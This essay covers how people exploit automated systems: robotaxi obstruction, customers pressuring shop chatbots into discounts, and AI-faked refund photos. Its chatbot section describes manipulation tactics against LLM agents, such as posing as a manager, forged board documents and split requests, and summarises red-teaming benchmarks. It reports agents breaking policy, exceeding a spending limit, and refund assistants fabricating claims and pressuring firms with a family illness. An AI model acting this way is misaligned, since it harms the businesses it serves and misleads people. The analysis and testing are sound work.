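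Passengers disagree about how bad it is to be stuck. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes before giving up. He told the New York Times, in an article The Star republished, that he had felt safe, partly because the car's cameras were recording, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, who filmed two men blocking her Waymo in 2024, felt "like a sitting duck" but still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing drivers who had made her uncomfortable.

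If only injuries mattered, the car should leave whenever staying is more likely than leaving to get someone badly hurt. Staying is clearly safer in most cases, because most people who block robotaxis are showing off or drunk and lose interest, and a locked door is enough. Watson's case was different once the windscreen began to break. A single rule for both situations works in the common one but fails in the rare one, when passengers most need help.

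Waymo also has its own interest in the car staying where it is. If the car stays and an attacker hurts the passenger, most people will blame the attacker, but if the car moves and crushes the attacker's foot, they will blame Waymo. Koopman makes the related point that insurance handles a pedestrian's broken leg much more easily than a passenger's personal safety. So the company's refusal to move the car isn't good evidence that staying is safer.

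Some improvements wouldn't depend on settling this question. For example, a passenger who could sound the horn could draw attention without putting anybody at risk.

### What has changed since

Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a police report about a man who stops his Toyota in front of Waymos, sets out cones so that they can't leave, and throws eggs at them. Waymo knows of at least 30 such attacks since it began service there in September. It put the cleaning bill at about $2,000, which doesn't include lost fares. Denver prosecutors have declined to file charges. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that in early December the police weren't sure they could charge him with anything.

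Passengers have seen little improvement either. Watson was attacked four months after Fulop, and Waymo's support staff gave both passengers the same answer. In July Barmann wrote that the company hadn't done much about the problem.

Regulators have done more for firefighters and police. Rules that California approved on 28 April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order driverless cars out of an area electronically (Zhou (2026), *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Since July, each car must also carry a device that lets emergency crews speak to a remote operator. These rules didn't prevent gridlock on 4 July, when Waymos had stalled in traffic lanes by the end of San Francisco's fireworks show. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo should have to prove it can keep people moving before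 it deploys its cars in such conditions.

A bill before the California Senate in April 2026 would require one remote assistant for every three robotaxis, which for a fleet of 3,000 means 1,000 assistants on duty instead of 70. The committee reviewed studies that put the workable number at two to twelve cars per assistant, so three is near the strict end. Companies would also have five minutes to move a drivable car that was blocking a lane and ten minutes to get a technician to an accident.

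Those deadlines would help a bus stuck behind a stalled car more than a passenger under attack. Sorman-Nilsson's ordeal lasted about five minutes, Fulop's six and Watson's ten, so all three would have been over or nearly over when a technician arrived on time. The bill would also require an emergency steering wheel in every driverless car, but for technicians, tow operators and emergency crews to use, not passengers.

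## Talking chatbots into discounts and other concessions

Someone has to stand next to a robotaxi in the street to stop it, but a customer who wants a concession can press a company's chatbot from home for an hour and start a new chat if that fails.

### How an agent comes to concede

Newer customer-service agents are large language models connected to a company's systems. The company gives the model a written policy and tools, which are functions it can call to look up an order, issue a credit or change a price.

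Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that give them what they asked for. As a result, a shop's chatbot can offer an 80% discount that nobody intended. Zhang (2025) argues in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that a small share of customers can exploit the helpfulness of these agents at the expense of everyone else.

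The habit becomes expensive once the model can create discount codes or set prices.

The agent also can't check much of what a customer tells it. It can look up whether a parcel has arrived, but probably not whether a manager promised something by phone yesterday. The company's instructions and the customer's messages both reach the model as text, so the model may believe a customer who claims to be the manager. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket in which the customer writes that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. An agent that summarises the ticket carelessly will report that agreement as fact.

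Customers can easily try again after a chatbot refuses a request, because many chatbots start each conversation afresh. A shop clerk would remember the earlier request and get irritated. Customers may also feel less guilty about pushing a machine than a person.

People who talk chatbots into discounts exploit the bots' tendency to accommodate users, which differs from a self-driving car's caution. The car brakes because its designers judged a short delay better than a death. Giving in to a stubborn customer protects nobody, and usually no one has weighed the discount against the refusal. A company can therefore make its chatbot refuse far more often without endangering anyone.

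A self-driving car is also much more predictable than a chatbot. Pedestrians need to be nearly certain that the car will stop before they step out, whereas a customer can tolerate a chatbot that gives in one time in twenty. The most a car can do is stop, but a chatbot's offer can keep growing for as long as the customer keeps talking.

### One dollar for a car, 80% off an order

In December 2023 a man named White was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did. According to a Business Insider article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, his screenshots spread and other people began testing what else the bot would do. One got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet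 of Watsonville* dates the incident to 18 December and quotes the bot calling the offer "legally binding". Others got cheap offers by posing as the dealership's manager, The Decoder reports.

The dealership adjusted the bot, but DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* describes a user who soon got it to agree to give cars away again. The dealership then stopped using it. In Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*, journalists tried the one-dollar offer on other dealers' bots and failed. The Watsonville bot could discuss prices but could not sell a car, so the dealer's loss was mostly embarrassment.

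In an anonymous post on a Reddit legal-advice forum on 6 February 2026, the owner of a small British firm said that a customer had spent about an hour talking to its chatbot and got it to offer 25% off, and then 80%. The post is the only evidence, so the details may be wrong. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* reports that the bot then produced a discount code, which the checkout rejected. The customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The order was worth about £8,000, and the customer threatened to sue, according to dev.ua. If £8,000 was the full price, honouring the 80% discount would have cost the firm £6,400.

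The owner had never given the bot any power over prices. It answered questions while the owner was away, and had done so for more than six months without trouble. But most customers had only asked questions, so those months were poor evidence of how it would handle someone seeking a concession.

### Claude runs a shop

A trial at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed the same weakness. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in San Francisco, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the goods and labour. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff.

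Employees quickly talked the agent running the shop into giving them discount codes, and people who already had a quote used the codes to lower it. The agent also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when staff were almost the only customers, the agent called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the codes. It was handing them out again within days, and the shop lost money.

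During the same weeks, the agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its developers had trained Claude to refuse such requests, but not to stick to a price.

For the second round, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It made several other changes at once:

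- The agent could always see what it had paid for each item, kept records of its customers, and could collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it research the price and delivery time of a product before giving a quote.
- A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.
- A third agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods.

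Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic mostly credits better instructions and the research step, which raised prices and made delivery estimates more realistic.

The chief executive did much worse. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It had announced a rule against pricing anything under a 50% margin, but the rule existed only in a message, and a refund gives up the whole sale. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared blind spots. It traces many of the problems to training that makes a model behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

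The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change, because the company altered the model, the tools and the instructions together. The customers, who were staff, had also grown tired of pressing for deals by then, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed just as easy to persuade.

The shop faced a harder test in mid-November 2025, when Anthropic installed it in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, writes in an article republished by To Vima that the older version of the agent refused improper requests while only a few colleagues were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, to hold a free-for-all, and another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. All the prices dropped to zero, and the shop was soon more than $1,000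 in the red.

After a week, the newer version took over, along with a second agent acting as its chief executive, and it refused price cuts for a while. A journalist then produced forged board documents suspending the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents and made everything free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had accumulated more text than it could keep track of and so stopped following its original instructions. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the one it sells to the public.

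The agent began with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. It still approved a PlayStation 5, which costs several times that limit, and the console arrived. Either nothing outside the model enforced the limit or a person let the purchase through.

Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an agent called Luna. In April, Luna would not lower the price of a $75 hoodie for a visitor or tell him the shop's margins, he told a reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). But when another customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, Luna agreed to give them a free sweatshirt, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. That may have been good marketing,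 if the customer made the video. Two anecdotes are too few to show whether Luna holds its prices better than Claudius did.

### Testing agents against persistent customers

Researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, to measure how well agents follow a company's policy. In most of these benchmarks, another language model plays the customer.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, adapted an existing test, keeping only the cases in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran each of these cases, 20 for an airline and 30 for a shop, four times. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, broke the airline's policy in 42.5% of runs when the simulated customer just kept asking, in 50% when the customer appealed to the agent's sympathy, and in 70% when the customer had read the policy and planned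 what to claim and what to leave out. The shop cases tested only whether the agent checked a customer's identity before acting, and GPT-4o failed in 6.7% of those runs.

Their figures also show that retrying helped customers who made plain requests, though less than it would have if each attempt were independent. A single attempt succeeded 42.5% of the time. Customers who tried twice succeeded at least once in 53.3% of cases, and those who tried three times in 57.5%. With independent attempts, two tries would have been enough 67% of the time. The gain was smaller because the agent granted some requests nearly every time and others hardly ever. A patient customer therefore gains more by finding out which requests work, and can then tell other people.

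An AI assistant could also do the patient haggling. Anthropic has run a marketplace over Slack in which Claude agents bought, sold and haggled for its staff without anyone approving the deals.

Zhang's benchmark covers more kinds of business, with 100 attempts across ten service areas and five models. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and the most reliable technique was to break a request into harmless-looking parts. Zhang scored only the agent's first reply and gave the agents no tools, so the results show how an agent replies under pressure, which may differ from how it would act.

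The most thorough recent test, *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), uses a simulated shop with 33 tools and 17 situations in which a customer wants something the policy explicitly forbids. The simulated customer can't see the policy. It has a plausible story and tactics such as urgency or a claim that another employee already said yes, and it changes tactics when the agent resists. If there is a permitted alternative, the customer eventually asks for it. The agent fails if it takes a forbidden action or doesn't complete the permitted one.

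| Agent | Customer without set tactics | Persistent customer with a story | Persistent customer, after an unrelated honest request | Persistent customer, with program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% | 35% |
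| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% | 37% |

The customer's story and tactics raised the average failure rate from about 20% to 39%, and an honest request earlier in the same conversation raised it to 56%. This second increase does not seem to come simply from agents losing track in longer conversations. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared conversations of similar length for two of the models, the failure rate was 57% after an honest request and 40% without one. Repeating the whole policy to the agent just before the attack did not lower the failure rate. They conclude that the successful first exchange builds a kind of rapport, which is plausible, though they measured only the behaviour and not its cause.

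The rates don't measure how often a real shop would lose money. If one customer in a hundred behaved like the simulated ones, an agent with a 28% failure rate would fail this way in about 3 of every 1,000 conversations. In some of those failures, a suspicious agent would have refused an honest request, which would lose the shop goodwill rather than money.

Being pushy may not help a customer whose story is true. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests an agent that has a written policy against simulated customers with eight different manners. In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy allowed some way to get what they wanted. The customers in *TACT-Bench* got past explicit prohibitions, but they were also lying and adjusting their story as they went. Companies could reasonably conclude that having many discretionary exceptions encourages customers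 to argue, and that flat rules encourage them to lie.

When a policy is unclear, a concession may not be a mistake. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on ambiguous shop policies and rates from 1 to 5 how much their conduct favours the customer and how much it favours the company.

### When the promise binds the company

A company may have to pay for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot had no power to grant anything. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply up to 90 days after flying. He applied in time and enclosed the death certificate, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after the flight.

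Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded the customer C$650.88 plus interest and tribunal fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*.

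The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate, and a customer had relied on them. Hinojosa wants courts to reach the same result through agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another. An agent has actual authority to do what the business has told it to do, and apparent authority to do what the business's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to think it may do. A chatbot with the business's branding, in the official customer-service window, looks authorised to speak for the business, and the customer can't see its instructions.

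Her argument rests on fairness to people who can't tell a real offer from a mistaken one, and Moffatt was such a person. He asked an honest question, got a believable answer and had no reason to doubt it. The British firm's customer spent an hour pushing the discount up, and the checkout then rejected the code. It is hard to say that this customer reasonably relied on the offer, and harder to say it of someone who offers a dollar for a new SUV.

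The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a customer politely asks whether there is any discount, and the bot, against its instructions, offers 15%. Shops do offer 15% off, so a reasonable person would believe the offer, and under Hinojosa's argument the shop should be bound by it. If the customer had instead got the discount by claiming to be a nurse, the offer would look just as ordinary, but the customer would know it was based on a lie. To tell the two cases apart, the shop would have to keep the conversation and check whether the customer was a nurse, which it probably wouldn't bother to do for 15% of a small order.

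Hinojosa considers the objection that liability will discourage companies from trying chatbots, and answers that it will push them to build better ones. She also thinks a standard disclaimer in the chat window should not protect a company from liability. Her argument is strongest when a chatbot misinforms a customer. A rule that made firms honour any concession a customer could talk a chatbot into would reward people for manipulating chatbots, and small firms would be the least able to afford it.

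Some companies honor their AI's offers without a ruling. A BMW dealership reinstated an offer its AI had made after CBC News asked about it, according to a 2026 story reposted by ValueSubtracted, *BMW dealership reinstated the AI offer after hearing from CBC News*.

### Keeping the limits outside the conversation

The main defence is to let the model talk and have an ordinary program decide what it can give away. In a typical design, a discount goes through these steps:

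1. The model sends the program a request with the order number and the discount it proposes.
2. The program looks up the order, the price and any earlier concessions in the company's records.
3. It compares the request with fixed limits that the model can't change.
4. It applies the discount or refuses it, and returns the result with any options that are allowed.
5. The model passes the result on to the customer.

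The customer's words affect only the discount the model requests. An hour of persuasion may lead the model to request 80% off a £200 order, but if the limit is 10%, the program refuses. The limit has to apply to the order rather than the conversation, or a customer could get £20 off, open a new chat and get another £20 off the same order.

A second language model supervising the first is not equivalent to a program that checks each action, because a customer can persuade the second model too, as the shop's chief executive showed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested both approaches. Program checks cut the failure rate by about 8 percentage points on average, and a second model that read the whole conversation cut it by about 9. They also used a score that gives credit for refusing a forbidden request only to the extent that the agent can complete similar honest ones. The program raised that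 score by nearly 9 points and the second model by only 2, so the second model's slightly better protection came with more trouble for honest customers.

Even with the program checks, the agents failed 31% of the time. The checks used only the company's records and the details of the proposed action, so they missed violations evident only in the dialogue. A program can refuse an 80% discount by checking the price, but it has no such way to check whether a vase arrived broken, so a limit on refunds has to rely on something other than the customer's word.

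A program that controls a chatbot's actions still leaves the model free to make promises. The British firm's checkout was such a program, and it correctly rejected a code that the firm had never issued. The dispute arose because the customer cited the bot's promise in a part of the order form that no program checked. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes tasks that test for such promises. In one, the agent has no tool that can issue a credit, and it fails if it tells the customer that the credit is on its way. In another, a customer demands a refund far above the small credit that the policy allows, and the agent fails if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request to the finance department. A company can reduce the risk by having the program write any message that contains a price or an offer, and by stating in the chat that only offers shown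 at checkout are valid, although Hinojosa would not let it rely on the statement alone.

Customers can also learn the limit itself. Suppose a shop buys an item for £70, sells it for £100 and lets its agent give up to 10% off to customers who seem likely to leave. Once customers know this, they will all act as if they might leave, and the shop's profit on each item will fall from £30 to £20. The limit caps the loss on each order but not the number of people who claim the discount, so the safest maximum is a discount the shop could afford to give everyone.

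## Refund abuse under lenient automated rules

Some shops and shopping platforms automatically pay small refund claims if the customer gives a reason and perhaps a photograph. Anyone who knows this can report an intact item as broken and keep both the item and the money.

### When paying is cheaper than checking

Let *c* be the cost of checking a claim, *v* its value, and *f* the share of claims that are false. Paying every claim loses *f* × *v* per claim on average, while checking every claim costs *c*, so automatic approval is cheaper when *f* × *v* is below *c*. For a $20 claim that takes $6 of an employee's time to check, approval is cheaper as long as fewer than 30% of claims are false. If a check costs more than the claim is worth, approval is cheaper even if every claim is false.

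Requiring customers to return an item also lets the seller check their claim. According to Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*, sellers waive returns when handling and inspecting the goods would cost more than the goods are worth. A worker at a Chinese shopping platform told Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, that claims of up to 20 yuan, a little under $3, mostly go straight through.

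The weak point of the calculation is *f*, because the company measured it while employees were still checking claims and lies often failed. Suppose a shop with 50,000 customers gets 1,000 claims of $20 a month, and 50 of them are false. Checking them all costs $6,000 and paying the false ones would cost only $1,000, so the shop stops checking. Some customers notice and tell others. If 250 more customers, or one in 200, start making a false claim each month, the total reaches 300 and the shop loses $6,000 a month to them, as much as it used to spend on checks.

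At that point 24% of claims are false, so a manager who waits for the 30% threshold will react too late. The threshold is calculated as if the number of liars were fixed, but checking claims again would reduce that number. The manager probably won't know the percentage, since a shop that doesn't check claims can't count the false ones.

Customers exploited generous return policies long before they could fake photographs with AI. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) reviews research on this, including an early study by Harris of how shoppers take advantage of liberal rules, and concludes that consumers can behave strategically.

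### How many claims a shop has to check

A shop can deter lying without checking every claim. Suppose it checks claims at random with probability *q*, and a customer it catches lying gets no refund and also loses *F*, perhaps a fine or an account they value. A liar gains the refund, *v*, with probability 1 − *q* and loses *F* with probability *q*. On average, lying stops being profitable when *q* reaches *v* / (*v* + *F*).

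With a $20 claim and a $180 penalty, the shop in the example needs to check 10% of claims. That would cost it $600 a month instead of $6,000, and it could use the sample to estimate how many claims are false. If the only penalty is refusal, *F* is zero and the shop has to check every claim.

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a lie. If checks catch only a share *d* of lies, the shop has to check 1/*d* times as many claims. The last column of this table sets *d* to 61%, because Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people trying to spot AI-made content were right about that often.

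| What a caught liar loses besides the refund | Share to check if checks catch every lie | Share to check if checks catch 61% of lies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | No share is enough |
| $2 | 91% | No share is enough |
| $20 | 50% | 82% |
| $180 | 10% | 16% |
| $980 | 2% | 3% |

The $2 row could describe a shop that bans customers who lie to get refunds but lets them open a new account for the price of a phone number. A ban deters people only if they value the account.

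Guilt also reduces the number of checks a shop needs. A customer who would feel $5 worth of guilt about lying gains only $15 from a false $20 claim, so with the $180 penalty the shop can check 7.5% of claims instead of 10%. Since the American players felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person, a shop that replaces its refund staff with software may need to check more claims.

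One Chinese merchant told Zhang and colleagues that customers who send fake pictures are betting that the shop can't tell. Customers who are caught still have the item, so "they have no cost". These shops are in the top row of the table. Because their checks are imperfect, lying will remain profitable until someone adds a penalty, however much the shops check.

### "Refund only" on Chinese platforms

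Chinese shopping platforms ran the largest trial of refunds without returns, mostly at merchants' expense. Pinduoduo, a budget platform owned by PDD Holdings, introduced the policy in 2021 for perishable goods, according to TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds* (2025). The policy then spread to every kind of product and was normal across the industry by 2023.

The approval formula works only if whoever sets the rule also pays for the false claims. On these platforms, the merchant usually lost both the goods and the payment. If a platform bears a share *s* of the loss, it will prefer automatic approval while *f* × *s* × *v* is below *c*, which is nearly always the case when *s* is close to zero. Slides from a panel at UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, use "refund only" as the typical example of platforms sacrificing merchants' interests to please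 consumers under competitive pressure.

TechNode reports that the policy was meant to curb false advertising and low-quality goods. Few buyers will pay to send back a shoddy phone case, so without an easy refund the seller keeps the money and has little reason to improve. But because refunds are granted without investigation, good sellers also lose money when customers lie.

Merchants eventually protested. In July 2024, hundreds of people gathered at an office in southern China of Temu, PDD's international platform (Yu and Roantree, 2025, *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy*). Officials held closed-door seminars with merchants and platforms around September, and the market regulator and the commerce ministry ordered PDD to change the policy because it unfairly burdened small merchants (The Standard, *PDD ordered to fix refund policy*).

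On 22 April 2025, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou announced that they were revising their rules and seeking public comments, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter told Yu and Roantree that the government had met the platforms and concluded that the practice must end by July, after which merchants would decide whether to refund customers who kept the goods. In August, a deputy head of the State Administration for Market Regulation said officials had urged platforms to remove the policy completely (GMT8 Press, *Deng Zhiyong, Director of the Market Supervision Administration*, 2025).

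The regulator and China's internet authority then made the change binding in a regulation, Order 116, issued on 18 December 2025 and effective from 1 February 2026. Article 27 forbids platforms from forcing merchants, openly or in disguise, to accept refunds without returns. Article 21 lets a platform ease one side's burden of proof, but a platform that does so must identify and deal with people who abuse the easier rule.

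Platforms can still side with the buyer in a dispute. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a clothes seller, Li Ran, whose customer complained about the size and asked for a refund without a return. They agreed that the buyer would cut up the garment first, which can replace a return because a buyer who has destroyed the clothes gains nothing by lying. But the cuts in the buyer's photograph had suspiciously regular zigzag edges, and the garment's bow and pattern had disappeared. When Li pointed this out, the buyer dropped the request, then applied again the next day and asked the platform to step in. Li refused the refund, but the platform paid the buyer.

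This happened months after the new regulation took effect. One dispute can't show how often platforms still do this, and nobody seems to have published counts of such refunds from before and after the change.

### Photographs as proof

Photographs used to be an easy and fairly good check on refund claims, because a customer without a broken item had to break one or know how to edit a picture. Image generators have removed most of that effort. A merchant in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that more people now make fakes because anyone can do it by typing an instruction. Interviewees described fake images of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and neatly snapped phone cases. One had seen a single fake picture used to claim compensation from four shops at once.

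The best-documented case is from Hengshan, a county in Hunan province. A man surnamed Tan ordered durians and cherries online, used AI to make them look rotten in photographs, got refunds and resold the fruit cheaply. 央视新闻's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, says he placed more than 100 orders in four months and obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries, worth a little over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300). Police arrested him on 26 January 2026 and found 75 phones at his home, according to 衡阳晚报's *湖南一男子网购生鲜用AI技术恶意索赔、转卖牟利1.6万元* (2026).

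The court sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan. Because he had repaid everything, it would normally have given six to nine months, possibly suspended, but he already had a fraud conviction from 2024. He must have known that courts punish fraud, so he probably thought that nobody would catch him. If each order had carried a 1% risk of being caught, then by the formula a penalty of about 24,000 yuan would have made his claims, worth roughly 250 yuan each, unprofitable. Most people would pay more than that to avoid a year in prison, so the penalty was large enough, but it deters only people who think they might face it.

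Sellers can rarely afford to prove that a picture is fake. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes a durian seller who compared a buyer's photograph of a mouldy fruit with his own packing video and saw that they showed different durians. He twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city, searched the bins near the buyer's home and recovered the packaging. The police eventually found that the buyer had faked the images. The seller had spent more than 5,000 yuan, about 25 times the value of the claim.

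Most sellers don't report customers for refund abuse. One fruit seller told Zhang and colleagues that reporting a customer is never worth the labour, because an order earns a profit of about one yuan. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed about merchants' work said that producing evidence takes merchants far more effort than making a claim takes a buyer.

Buyers can also threaten to leave a bad review, which can hurt a shop's ranking in search results. One clothing seller said a bad review costs more than the shop earns from selling several garments. Such a seller loses more money by refusing a false claim than by paying it, even when the claim is obviously false and checking it costs nothing. The study is based on interviews with 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud, so it explains well how sellers end up in this position but can't show how common the problem is.

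Takeaway food is an easy target because sellers don't want the meal back. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) reports cases across Britain in which customers used altered images of mould, undercooked meat and foreign objects to seek refunds and compensation. The information comes from Food Alert, a consultancy that food businesses pay for advice.

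The head of the U.S. bedding company Boll & Branch received photographs of supposedly torn sheets. The tear didn't look like frayed cotton, and one image still had an AI watermark, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands battle a surge*. Shops can describe only the fakes they catch, which are careless ones like these, so their examples make the problem look smaller and easier to detect than it is.

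Insurers, banks and employers face the same problem because they also pay claims based on images. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists fake images of car damage, cheques and expense receipts.

Sellers can fake pictures too. Kotaku reported that an Airbnb host used an AI-made image of a filthy toilet against a guest (Walker, 2026, *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*). Some Chinese sellers use AI images to suppress bad reviews, according to a summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025). If companies respond to fake photographs by believing the seller whenever there is doubt, dishonest sellers can exploit the rule instead of dishonest customers.

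### People who claim in bulk

The large losses from refund abuse come from people who make false claims repeatedly for income. A shopper who lies once about a $20 item costs a shop very little.

A 17-year-old in Shanghai, surnamed Lu, noticed that a cosmetics platform let customers type in the courier's tracking number by hand when they asked for a return (Palat, *Teen jailed for 11,900-order cosmetics refund scam worth $570,000*). The platform required returns but treated a tracking number as proof of one. Lu filed 11,900 refund requests, sent nothing back and resold the cosmetics. SCMP's *China teen makes fraudulent returns on cosmetics platform, profiting US$570,000 from resale* (2026) reports that he gained 4 million yuan and that a Shanghai court sentenced him to six years in prison in July 2025.

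That is about 340 yuan a claim, enough to make checking worthwhile. A simple program could have caught him by waiting until a courier had scanned the parcel.

Some refund abusers work in groups. People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described professionals who use grey-market phone numbers to open many accounts, and warehouses that exist only to process returns and collect the platform's shipping subsidies. Others wait until the platform has paid an early refund, then post the goods and immediately ask the courier to send the parcel back to them. Sellers advertise refund software on messaging apps, and customers who buy it don't have to learn a company's rules themselves.

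An honest customer who delegates a refund claim to an AI assistant may end up submitting a false one. In October 2026, the testing company Vals AI asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train journey after the 28-day deadline had passed. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some made things up, one emailed a politician's office 50 times, and one tried to pressure five companies by telling them about an illness in the customer's family.

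### How much money companies lose

The most widely quoted American figures come from the National Retail Federation, a trade body, and Happy Returns, a company that handles returns. Shops took back goods worth about $849.9 billion in 2025, and roughly 9% of this was fraudulent, according to Practical Ecommerce. That would be about $76 billion. This includes every kind of fraudulent return, both in physical shops and online, so most of it may have nothing to do with automatic approval.

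Estimates of the use of AI-made evidence are weaker. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) reports Forter's finding that refund claims using such evidence had risen by 15%. Forter sells fraud detection, so it gains when retailers worry, and a 15% rise means little without the starting number. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of merchants reported more abuse of refunds and other policies than a year earlier, but that doesn't show how much abuse there was before or how much it increased.

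To use the approval formula, a shop needs to know what share of its own unchecked claims are false, and none of these figures provides that. It would learn more from checking a random sample of its claims than from any industry estimate.

### What companies check instead

Most companies don't check claims at random. They concentrate on the claims that look riskiest.

Platforms usually check an account's claim history first. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that platforms approve a normal account's first few refund requests directly and look harder at accounts that claim often. This is sensible for honest customers, who rarely need many refunds. But the rule is itself lenient, and someone who learns it and has enough phones and accounts can keep making first claims.

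Each merchant sees only a customer's history in its own shop, while the platform sees all of the customer's orders. Merchants partly make up for this by posting suspicious photographs in group chats, where other sellers may recognise them. Ten of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules hindered the creation of a shared database across platforms.

Risk scores combine claim history with other signals, such as the price and how well the customer's story fits the order. Zhang and colleagues report that these scores work much better in research than against organised fraud. One method was 84.6% accurate in earlier research, but against sophisticated groups, others missed about a third of fraudsters or wrongly accused many customers.

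Human reviewers can request video from several angles, compare the picture with how the product is made, or offer a replacement instead of money. Several interviewees found offering a replacement useful because liars usually want the cash. Some honest customers will also turn it down, for instance if they needed the item for a birthday that has passed. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus shop in Zhejiang province that films each package before sending it, though the video can't show what happens to the fruit on the way.

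Requiring extra evidence from customers protects sellers less as AI improves. China Daily also reported that a shop in the city of Yiwu asked a customer to film themselves cutting up a pair of shoes that cost just over 10 yuan. The customer first sent what seemed to be an AI-made video, and cut up the shoes only when the shop insisted.

Reviewers also told Zhang and colleagues that they had too many cases to analyse, that their bonuses depended on how quickly they replied, and that nobody rewarded them for spotting fraud. Adding human review achieves little if the reviewers earn more by approving refunds.

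Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 interviewed, proposes letting software handle small, ordinary claims and sending large orders, new accounts and frequent claimants to a person who can compare the shipping video, the original photographs and the courier's records. This would focus human review where *f* × *v* is probably highest. Someone with many accounts could still exploit the small claims, so a person should also check a random sample of them.

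### Honest customers who get refused

Tan took about $2,300 worth of fruit, and his fraud also hurt his neighbours. Shopping platforms marked the whole of Hengshan county as high-risk, and a police officer told the state broadcaster that residents couldn't buy durians or cherries online because sellers saw the address and didn't ship. Scoring by location is cheap and probably did reduce false claims, but nearly everyone it punished was innocent.

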